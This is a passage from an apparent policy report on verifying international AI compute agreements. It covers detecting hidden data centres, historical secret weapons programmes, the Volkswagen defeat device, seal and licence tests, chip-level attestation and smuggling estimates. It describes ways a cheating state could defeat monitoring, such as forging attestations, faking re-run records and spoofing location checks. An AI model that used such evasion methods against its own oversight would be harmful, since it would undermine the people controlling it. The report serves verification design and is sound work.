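*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, divides chip control into three tasks that fit these routes: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go from the factory into monitored facilities, and having inspectors find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten then sorted the measures from eight proposals under these three headings. The counts below come from adding up the entries in their tables.

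| Problem | Kinds of measure | Proposals with at least one | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop misuse of monitored chips | 15 | 8 | 56 |
| Bring new chips under monitoring | 11 | 8 | 34 |
| Find hidden chips | 8 | 6 | 30 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals pay most attention to monitored chips. The totals support this, but they partly reflect how finely the paper divides each problem. On average, each kind of measure for finding hidden chips appears in as many proposals as each kind for monitored chips. More importantly, two proposals, one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues and the other by Anthony Aguirre, list no measures for finding hidden chips. A third, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, relies on satellites, aircraft and electricity records but does not provide for informants.

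Each of the first two problems has a crude last resort. Governments can switch off a monitored data centre whose work they can't verify, and they can halt chip production because there are so few factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Both solutions would work about as well if a smaller number of chips were dangerous, although monitoring would cost more.

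Nobody can fall back on switching off hidden chips without first finding them. As better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous run needs, a hidden site can be smaller, so inspectors have to search many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this part of an agreement to fail first. They add that research money might still do more good on the other two problems, where progress may be easier. If no new chips escape monitoring, inspectors have to search only once, when the agreement begins, and any chips they miss then wear out.

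*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips through the supply chain over trying to detect secret data centres, partly because distributed training could let many small sites work as one. But even a perfect record of new chips would not cover those already in circulation.

### What shows from outside

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large-scale AI development is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs so much physical equipment. This is true of the largest sites, but the physical signs are weaker at smaller sites.

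| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power use | Cooling equipment | Known data centres at or above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

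A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. American buildings of that size rarely have cooling towers, so one with them would look odd. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre shipping container and use about as much electricity as a mid-sized shop with a lot of refrigeration. The United States has millions of commercial customers in that range. These figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who took the counts from a 2023 industry survey.

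The best direct test is a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed the other four, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites is a small sample. Even if the program found half of all small sites, it would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score on large sites is also less impressive than it sounds, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many there were. To be 95% sure that a method finds at least nine sites in ten, a tester needs it to find 29 out of 29. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the program mistook something else for a data centre. No government had tried to hide the sites in the sample.

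Governments could run a better test quite cheaply. One team would choose a few dozen real data centres of different sizes, including some that are not on any public list, and mix them with similar buildings. A second team would then try to identify the data centres without being told which they were. The test would be worth repeating with sites that their owners had made some effort to disguise.

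Researchers have also tried to count the world's AI chips from public sources. Epoch AI, a research group, looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images and uses AI tools to search building permits and other documents for addresses. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites in Epoch's catalogue hold about 15% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips Epoch believes exist.

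Epoch set out to list the largest sites and used only public information, so its data don't show that 85% of chips are hidden. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch cautions that some sites are too obscure for anyone to mention, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. For a treaty between the United States and China, the location of the missing sites matters as much as their number. Epoch estimated that its earlier catalogue of chip clusters covered 43% of Meta's computing power but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

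Sales records work better. Epoch could match 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, without naming owners, and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

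Ownership records don't set a safe limit on hidden capacity if the cheat is a government. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell an inspector where it is, and a state could hide chips that its own companies bought openly. The records are still useful because inspectors can demand an explanation when they don't match a company's declaration. If they show that a company bought 200,000 chips and it declares 170,000, it has to explain the other 30,000. Chips that reached a country illegally are missing from such records, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

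Allowing for deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. At the training speeds worked out earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, and one with 100,000 would pass 10²⁷ in less than a year. A site at the top of this range could therefore exceed even the loosest limit in the eight proposals. Aguirre's proposal sets that limit, and it is one of the two that include no measure for finding such a site.

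Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure of 10,000 rests on Clymer's analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than public researchers can. They also consider the range for concealed sites very uncertain, since hardly anyone has studied it. They leave out consumer graphics chips, which might also be able to do forbidden work, and legal and political obstacles, which could stop inspectors before any technical limit does.

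### How many missing chips would matter

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its Plan A, a scenario for a deal between the United States and China, assumes that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in enormous data centres, and the governments would trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records.

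If that is right, the remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000 chips. If they were as fast as H100s and in one place, they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about three months. A 98.5% success rate would therefore not protect any of the compute limits in the eight proposals.

The AI Futures Project isn't worried by this because its plan would let monitored AI development continue at a controlled pace. A cheat with 1.5% of the chips would be competing against developers with the other 98.5%, and the group calculates that the cheat would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Under an agreement that stops everyone else at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same hidden chips would put the cheat ahead within days. An analyst who reads that "98.5% of chips can be tracked" therefore needs to know which kind of agreement the writer means.

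The estimate is rough. A passage from the group's analysis, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, gives China an 80% chance of secretly acquiring between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it starts a year before the deal and acts competently. The top of that range is 14 times the bottom. According to the same post, members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. The one-year head start also matters. Once governments announce that they are negotiating, a party that wants a hidden stock has good reason to start building one, so a tester should ask what the regime would know about chips sold before anyone signed.

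### Combining methods without drowning in alarms

No single method has to find everything. If three methods each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

But the methods may not fail independently. Suppose 40% of hidden sites are so well concealed that none of the three methods can find them, and each method finds five in six of the rest. Each method still finds half of all sites, but together they find just under 60%, and adding more methods with the same weakness would never raise the total above 60%. If a cheat has a form of concealment that always defeats all three methods, the chance that they find its hidden sites is zero.

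Satellites and aircraft are a poor combination because both show only the outside of a building. Koopmanschap and Barten regard electricity records as independent of images, because a site that looks ordinary may still use an odd amount of power. This is reasonable where inspectors can trust the records, but in many countries the government owns or controls the electricity company, and a government that is hiding a data centre could falsify its bills too. Informants and purchase records probably add more, because disguising a building from satellites does not stop a disgruntled engineer from reporting it.

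Combining methods also multiplies false alarms. With 30,000 candidate buildings, a method that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 300 needless inspections. If the country has one hidden site, at most one of those 300 or so alarms is real. Acting on an alarm from any of three methods makes the problem almost three times worse, while waiting for two of them to agree nearly removes it:

| When inspectors act | Chance of finding a hidden site | Needless inspections |
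|---|---|---|
| Any one method raises an alarm | 87.5% | about 890 |
| At least two agree | 50% | about 9 |
| All three agree | 12.5% | almost none |

The table assumes that the methods are independent in both their successes and their false alarms. No government would accept the false alarms that come with the 87.5% figure if they meant foreign inspectors entering 890 wrongly flagged buildings.

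Checking in stages would help, as it does with automatic monitors. After an alarm, analysts could order better images or find out who bought the building's electrical equipment, then inspect only the sites that still look suspicious. Concentrating on large sites would also help. If there are 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, a 1% error rate would mean only about 13 mistaken inspections. But a regime that does this accepts that it will not search for small sites, and it should set its thresholds accordingly.

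### How real secret programmes came to light

Large secret weapons programmes have rarely come to light through routine inspection. The dates for when each one began are approximate.

| Programme | Secret work began | Exposed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 1973 | 1989 to Western governments, 1992 to the public | Defectors, then a Russian admission |
| Iraqi enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections after a lost war |
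| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Mid-1980s for the research, about 2000 for the site | August 2002 | Exiled opposition group |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | September 2009 | Western intelligence |

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts could not determine the cause without access to the city. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme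 had existed.

Iran's two plants came to light sooner after construction began. An exiled opposition group revealed Natanz at a press conference in Washington. Western agencies may well have known about it already, and it is still unclear where the group got its information. Fordow is a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran hurriedly told the IAEA about it a few days before President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed it publicly. American officials said they had been watching the site for years.

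Both plants became public before they were finished and before either had begun producing enriched uranium in quantity. A uranium plant takes years to build, and the construction is visible from above. The equivalent stage for AI is when a party is buying chips, power equipment and cooling. Inspectors have their best chance of detection then, because the training run itself may last only weeks.

Natanz also shows that a duty to report can take effect too late. Iran had not accepted the IAEA's 1992 rule requiring earlier reporting, so it could argue that it did not have to declare the plant until 180 days before uranium arrived. (It had broken its agreement in other ways, by not reporting uranium it had imported and used in experiments.) Iran accepted the new rule in 2003, said in 2007 that it was going back to the old one, and then used the old one to defend its silence about Fordow. An AI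 agreement should require parties to report a data centre when they order the chips or begin construction, and should not let a party withdraw from that duty unilaterally.

These four cases probably make detection look better than it is, because nobody can list the programmes that have never come to light. South Africa came close to being one of them. It built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991, and the world learned of them officially only because the government chose to announce them in 1993, as SIPRI (2023) recounts. (It broke no treaty, since it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1991.)

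### How far to rely on informants and intelligence

Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and have strong precedents. The precedents do show that people can reveal things satellite images can't show. Images of Biopreparat's laboratories, some of which claimed to make vaccines, would have shown buildings much like a vaccine maker's, but Pasechnik could explain what the work was for.

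They are weaker evidence that insiders would expose a secret project quickly. About 16 years passed before the first senior insider defected. Most employees did not know the full purpose of their work, so suppose that only 1,000 did. That gives one defector per 16,000 person-years among informed staff. At the same rate, a two-year secret AI project whose true purpose was known to 200 people would have about a 2.5% chance of producing a defector. If those people were ten times as willing or able to talk, the chance would be about 22%.

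One case can't establish a rate, and 1,000 is a guess. Soviet scientists found it much harder to leave, or to contact anyone abroad, than most AI engineers do today. But the calculation gives some reason to doubt the common argument that a large secret project would surely leak. A leak may also come long after the model exists. Projects with a small staff and government backing worry a treaty's drafters most, and they are the least likely to leak.

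A verification regime can improve the odds that someone reports a secret project. It could offer informants money and residence in another country for them and their families, since somebody who exposes a state's secret project can't go home. It could give inspectors the right to interview engineers in private, and they could interview as many as possible so that the government can't tell who talked. It could also let people report directly to the international body, because a domestic hotline is of little use when the government that runs it is breaking the agreement. None of this would work well in a country that watches its engineers closely and punishes their relatives.

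Intelligence agencies detected Fordow sooner, but they kept quiet for their own reasons, because publishing a finding can expose the sources and methods behind it. The British and Americans also raised Pasechnik's information privately with Soviet leaders before the public heard of it. Other members may therefore keep relying on a treaty for years after one of them learns of a violation. A tester should date detection from the day someone who can act on the evidence receives it.

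An AI inspectorate would need the authority to accept intelligence from governments and act on it. The IAEA's board accepted outside information in 1993, when the agency asked for a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused, but the refusal was itself informative, and the agency could report it. An AI inspectorate would also need enough experts of its own to notice when a government gives it false or selective information.

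Informants' claims will sometimes be false. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany, who later admitted that he had made them up. IAEA inspectors were back in Iraq by then, and in March they reported no evidence that it had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway and found neither the laboratories nor a nuclear programme. It had made the mistake of trusting informants over inspectors who could go and look, whereas the mistake before 1991 had been to rely on inspectors who could see only what Iraq had declared.

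The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes involves installing verification hardware in the data centres. The finding is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's pessimism, because the hardware can monitor only the data centres where it is installed. A negotiator who cites the finding as evidence that an agreement would catch cheats should have to say what share of a country's chips would be in those data centres, and how anyone would know.

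## Testing the instruments that inspectors rely on

Inspectors often depend on measurements that the inspected party would like to falsify. Manufacturers usually test an instrument when nobody is trying to falsify its readings, so a good result may be a poor guide to how it would perform under a treaty. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests for years because their software detected when a test was under way and lowered emissions during it.

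### Cars that recognised the test

In 2005 Volkswagen decided to promote diesel cars heavily in the United States. The strictest American limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, was 31 milligrams per kilometre, about a sixth of what Europe allowed under its later Euro 5 standard. According to Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue*, a group in engine development could not meet the limit within the project's time and budget, so it altered the engine software. Regulators tested cars in a laboratory by running them on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The altered software, known in American law as a defeat device, detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

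The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable equipment and drove them on five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly roads. The two worst cars then passed the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory.

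The researchers had ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the engines were already warm, so cold starts could not explain the difference. They also drove one of the two worst cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but met it on flat stretches at a steady speed.

Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two worst cars were Volkswagens. The project's award was only about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Three cars were enough because Volkswagen had installed the software in whole model ranges. If it had been in only one car in a hundred, a random sample of three would have missed it 97% of the time. But the laboratory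 could have tested every Volkswagen in the country without finding anything wrong.

The road tests revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen repeated them, confirmed the high emissions and offered to recalibrate the engines as part of a planned service campaign. It admitted using the defeat device to regulators on 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the university's report. Two weeks later the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicly accused the company. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the standard and about 590,000 affected cars in the United States. Volkswagen puts the worldwide total at around 11 million. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

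An AI developer could likewise keep inspectors busy with technical explanations for an odd reading until a forbidden training run had finished.

### What Europe changed

In 2011, the European Commission's own researchers reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions. But the authorities that approved new cars did not check for defeat devices, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). When several governments retested diesel cars after the scandal, almost all recent models exceeded emissions limits on the road, some by more than ten times.

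Manufacturers had also exploited loose laboratory rules, for example on tyre pressure and brake adjustment. This was closer to avoidance than to evasion, and it affected carbon dioxide figures too. Official carbon dioxide emissions from new cars fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, but estimated emissions on the road fell by only 9%.

Since September 2017, the EU has required new car models to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. At first they could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable equipment is less accurate. It later cut this allowance to 1.43 times and then 1.1. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports road tests of 117 cars. Most of the older diesels emitted far more than the limit, some of them several grams per kilometre when the limit was 80 or 180 milligrams.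 All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules stayed within their road limits.

That is good evidence that the change worked, at least in the conditions the new test covers. The test does not cover temperatures below −7°C or aggressive driving, and the European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might design cars to be clean only within the test's limits. The EU's new rules therefore include surprise tests and let independent groups run their own, although the cost may discourage these groups.

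The new laboratory test created an incentive to cheat in the other direction. Future carbon dioxide targets were to be percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point, so a manufacturer could make its targets easier to meet by first declaring high emissions. Among 114 newly approved vehicles, the declared figures averaged about 4.5% above the measured ones, and the largest gap was 15%. The Commission decided to calculate the starting point from measured values instead. An AI agreement that required percentage cuts in computing would also need a measured baseline instead of a declared one.

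### Breaking seals on purpose

Inspectors put seals on containers and equipment to tell whether anyone has opened them. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, explains that a seal records entry but, unlike a lock, doesn't prevent it. An attacker defeats a seal by opening it and then restoring or replacing it without leaving signs that an inspector would notice.

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, spent years trying to do this. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covers 79 seals that used no electricity, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security. The team defeated all 79 with quick, simple methods. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, report the same result for 94 seals, including electronic ones. By the time of DC Velocity's *it's in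 the way that you use it*, the team had tested more than 200 and defeated every one, often in less than two minutes. (These totals probably overlap.)

Expensive seals were not reliably better. The team found that small, cheap changes would greatly improve many seals, and that how people used a seal mattered more than which type they bought. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) also proposed a different design. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove that evidence. An "anti-evidence" seal stores secret information and erases it when someone opens the seal, so the intruder has to restore information they never had. This sounds like an improvement, but a team other than its designers should try to defeat it before anyone relies on it.

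The team could study the seals and practise, so its perfect record does not mean that every attack in the field would succeed. But a government cheating on a treaty could also study and practise. Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that a security programme may still work when one of its seals fails. It may fail, though, if the inspectors have no other way to notice a break-in.

### Buying radioactive material with bogus papers

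The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tried to defeat paperwork checks rather than devices. Its undercover investigators tried to buy industrial equipment containing radioactive material, which terrorists could use in a "dirty bomb" that scatters contamination. Buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or from a state that issues licences in its place.

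| GAO report | Attempt | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Licence applications from two bogus companies | The commission granted one in 28 days. Investigators withdrew the other when Maryland planned a site visit. | The commission briefly suspended licensing and added visits or meetings for unknown applicants. |
| 2016 | Licence applications from three bogus companies | One succeeded and two failed. | Regulators revised their guidance and training. |
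| 2022 | Orders to two suppliers with forged licences | Both suppliers shipped the material, and investigators refused delivery. | GAO asked the commission to make suppliers check these licences with the regulator. |

In 2007 the investigators altered their genuine licence to remove the limit on quantity, and suppliers still offered to sell to them. In 2016 a state official visited the empty premises of one bogus company, accepted assurances about what it would install, and approved it. The investigators then used the licence, and an altered copy of it, to arrange purchases from two suppliers. Each order was small enough to escape the strictest controls, although the combined quantity was large enough to require them. By 2022 the investigators no longer applied for a licence.

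The first repair made licences harder to obtain, but suppliers still relied on paper licences that anyone could alter. The commission already required suppliers to verify licences for the two most dangerous categories of material, but it did not tell its staff to draft a similar rule for the next category until December 2021, more than 14 years after the first test. An AI regime could have the same weakness if a chip seller or cloud provider accepted a permit without checking it with the authority that issued it. Repeating the attack after each repair would help find such problems.

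### Six ways to verify what chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for verifying how a party uses AI chips. Under this plan, inspectors must check four things: that the party produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says, that these models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that the party is not hiding a large stock of chips elsewhere.

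The proposed scheme has six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, do all four tasks without the other layers.

| Layer | What it would show | What it depends on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Owners and makers cannot secretly defeat the features | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
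| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Taps see enough traffic and can read it | Needs new analysis and perhaps redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors and re-running | Whether declared work is reproducible and explains the chips' activity | Fake records fail the re-run, and sensor estimates are accurate | Important technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Somebody is willing and able to report | Could start soon |
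| Interviews | Violations that employees reveal by accident | Accomplices cannot all lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Violations that spies or intercepted messages reveal | Agencies can get the evidence | Already in use |

The plan covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. At the training speed used earlier, 2,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs one-sixth that size, so even a complete version of the plan might not verify compliance.

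The first layer relies on attestation, a report that a chip signs about its own state. Secure boot lets the chip run only approved system software, which can record what code and data the chip uses. The chip then signs this record with a secret key. The signature shows that the signer had the key, so anyone who extracts the key can sign false records.

Such features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues describe a graduate student with a laptop who broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an independent attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they forged attestations from recent Intel and AMD processors and used them to undermine Nvidia's protections for AI chips. The attack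 requires physical access to the machine, and manufacturers generally do not promise to defend against attacks of that kind. Under a treaty, the party that inspectors suspect would have this access because it would own the building.

Cooperative trials are still useful. The UK's AI Security Institute has used these features to test an AI system confidentially with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but neither was trying to cheat. Fixing a hardware flaw may also mean replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

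A chip could also count its own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that H100s already have counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and software can access them too easily for a treaty to rely on them. In April 2026 the paper still rated tamper-resistant metering as needing research, and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes. It estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the technology.

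**Devices outside the chip.** Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both governments could examine a simple design and fit it to existing chips. A network tap copies a random sample of the data that chips exchange. If a developer claims to be running one model but the traffic matches another, inspectors can investigate. But encryption makes the sample useless unless the owner shares the key, and a tap between servers misses traffic inside them. The owner also needs assurance that the tap isn't a spying device.

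Inspectors could repeat random segments of a declared training run on chips they trust and compare the results. The formula for sampling sites also gives the chance of picking a false segment. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 100 of them. Inspectors who repeat 1% of the segments have a 63% chance of picking a false one. With 300 false segments, the chance is 95%. This requires only about 1% of the original computing, plus the trusted chips. However, researchers have shown that a cheat may be able to construct records that pass a re-run without having done the work. If only half of the false segments fail when repeated, the chance of detecting the cheating falls to 39% with 100 false segments and 78% with 300.

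Re-running also cannot detect work the developer never declared. To find such work, inspectors are supposed to estimate the chips' total computing from power meters and other sensors, then compare it with the declared amount. The comparison will always have some error. If it is accurate to within 5% at a site with 100,000 H100s, for example, the work of up to 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. Those chips could reach the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, in six days, but would take about 16 years to reach the loosest, 10²⁷ FLOP. The same sensors could therefore be good enough to enforce the loosest limit but useless for enforcing the strictest.

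*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so nobody can yet calculate how many compliant data centres such a system would wrongly flag. MIRI's *Summary* and other published assessments also express doubt that current methods for telling inference from training would work against a party trying to evade them.

**Location checks.** A trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that whatever answered is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. Several servers can narrow down the area, though usually not to a single building. This may be enough to show that a chip has left the country, which is why American lawmakers want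 such checks against smuggling. But MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's key and have another device answer from the declared location. Random visits to see the chips would make this deception riskier for the attacker.

According to MIRI, governments could almost immediately send inspectors to count chips and install cameras. Baker and colleagues treat cameras and searches for undeclared sites only as supplements to the six layers. A camera can show that nobody removed a server or opened a sensor's case, but not what the server computed. The camera also needs protection, so an inspector would probably put a seal on it. The Los Alamos results suggest choosing that seal carefully and checking the camera in person.

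### How far the layers cover for one another

The layers have different weaknesses. If a chip's signed record is false, it may not match the chip's network traffic or power use. To tamper with all three, a developer would need engineers and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, and neither list is likely to include everyone who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore expect the human layers to catch violations directly and to make the technical layers harder to defeat.

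The six layers seem less independent than the description "largely independent" suggests. Taps and sensors may rely on the same trusted chips to analyse their data and on similar sealed cases, so one successful attack could affect both. Close surveillance of engineers would weaken all three human layers at once. Against a determined state, six layers may provide little more protection than three truly independent ones would. The human layers will also weaken if AI systems take over more of the work.

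Baker and colleagues expect the three technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. They found a plausible defence against every evasion method they identified, but a system's designers are not the best people to list ways to evade it. An agreement signed now would have to depend mainly on inspectors, cameras, informants and intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes and running pilots, then asking the best available attackers to break the instruments before manufacturing them in quantity. This order is essential for hardware because some flaws cannot be fixed later. A government could give the attackers what a cheating state would have, including sample devices, design documents, control of the building and several months to work. The attackers should report how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded, and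 how much time and money each took. Once the designers have fixed the flaws, a new team should attack the instruments again. A separate trial in data centres that comply with the agreement would measure false alarms.

Even a long run of failed attacks would be limited evidence that an instrument is secure, because a cheat needs only one attack that works and can use it at every site with the same instrument. Satellite analysts who find 29 data centres out of 29 can estimate their success rate on similar sites, but failed attacks don't give a similar estimate of a cheat's chances, because a cheat doesn't choose an attack at random. Parties could limit the damage from a successful attack by using instruments from more than one designer and keeping some of the checks secret. They could also require resident inspectors at the largest data centres until the instruments have survived several rounds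 of attack.

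## What chip export controls show about leakage

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China through export controls. These are the closest thing to a real-world test of compute control, although China never agreed to them. They show how buyers evade a licensing system and how long the authorities take to notice.

### Who needs a licence and who checks the buyer

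Until November 2026, an exporter needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. A licence was also needed for any buyer headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever the chips were going, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Malaysia and Singapore were not among the 40, so a seller could ship to a local company there without a licence, and had to judge for itself whether the customer would keep the chips.

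American chip firms often don't know where their chips end up, and the law gives them little reason to find out. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, explain that an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew about a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. A company that does only the minimum checks therefore runs less legal risk than one that asks questions and gets worrying answers.

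The US Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to check for violations. In 2025 it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and in 2024 it reportedly had two Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls.

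### How many chips got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from the market for them in China. Selling the chips is legal there, so sellers advertise and journalists can find them. The method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI, which took the method from Grunewald and Fist, uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Values near the middle of these ranges, such as 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sales per seller, where the top of the range is nearly 60 times the bottom.

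Grunewald and Fist work at or with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist warn that this figure is probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

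The published estimates have risen quickly since CNAS (2023) guessed that only a small number of chips would reach China that year.

| Source | Year of smuggling | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | Hundreds | Up to the low thousands |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

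The two figures for 2024 are close, but they don't confirm each other, because they rely on partly the same method and much of the same reporting.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combines the market method with a list of alleged diversions. The listed cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that. One is a criminal case about servers from a company widely believed to be Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that rents out computing power. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 are missing, which does not prove that they are in China.

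Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It assumed about a quarter, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That guess affects the estimate more than any of the cases do. If all the allegations were true, 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80%, and 2.8 million at 10%. After discounting for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, Epoch AI gets a median of 530,000 from the diversion cases and 700,000 from the market method.

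Smugglers seem to have moved at least tens of thousands of chips a year, and probably more than 100,000. Any single figure is best quoted with the range.

### What prosecutors have alleged

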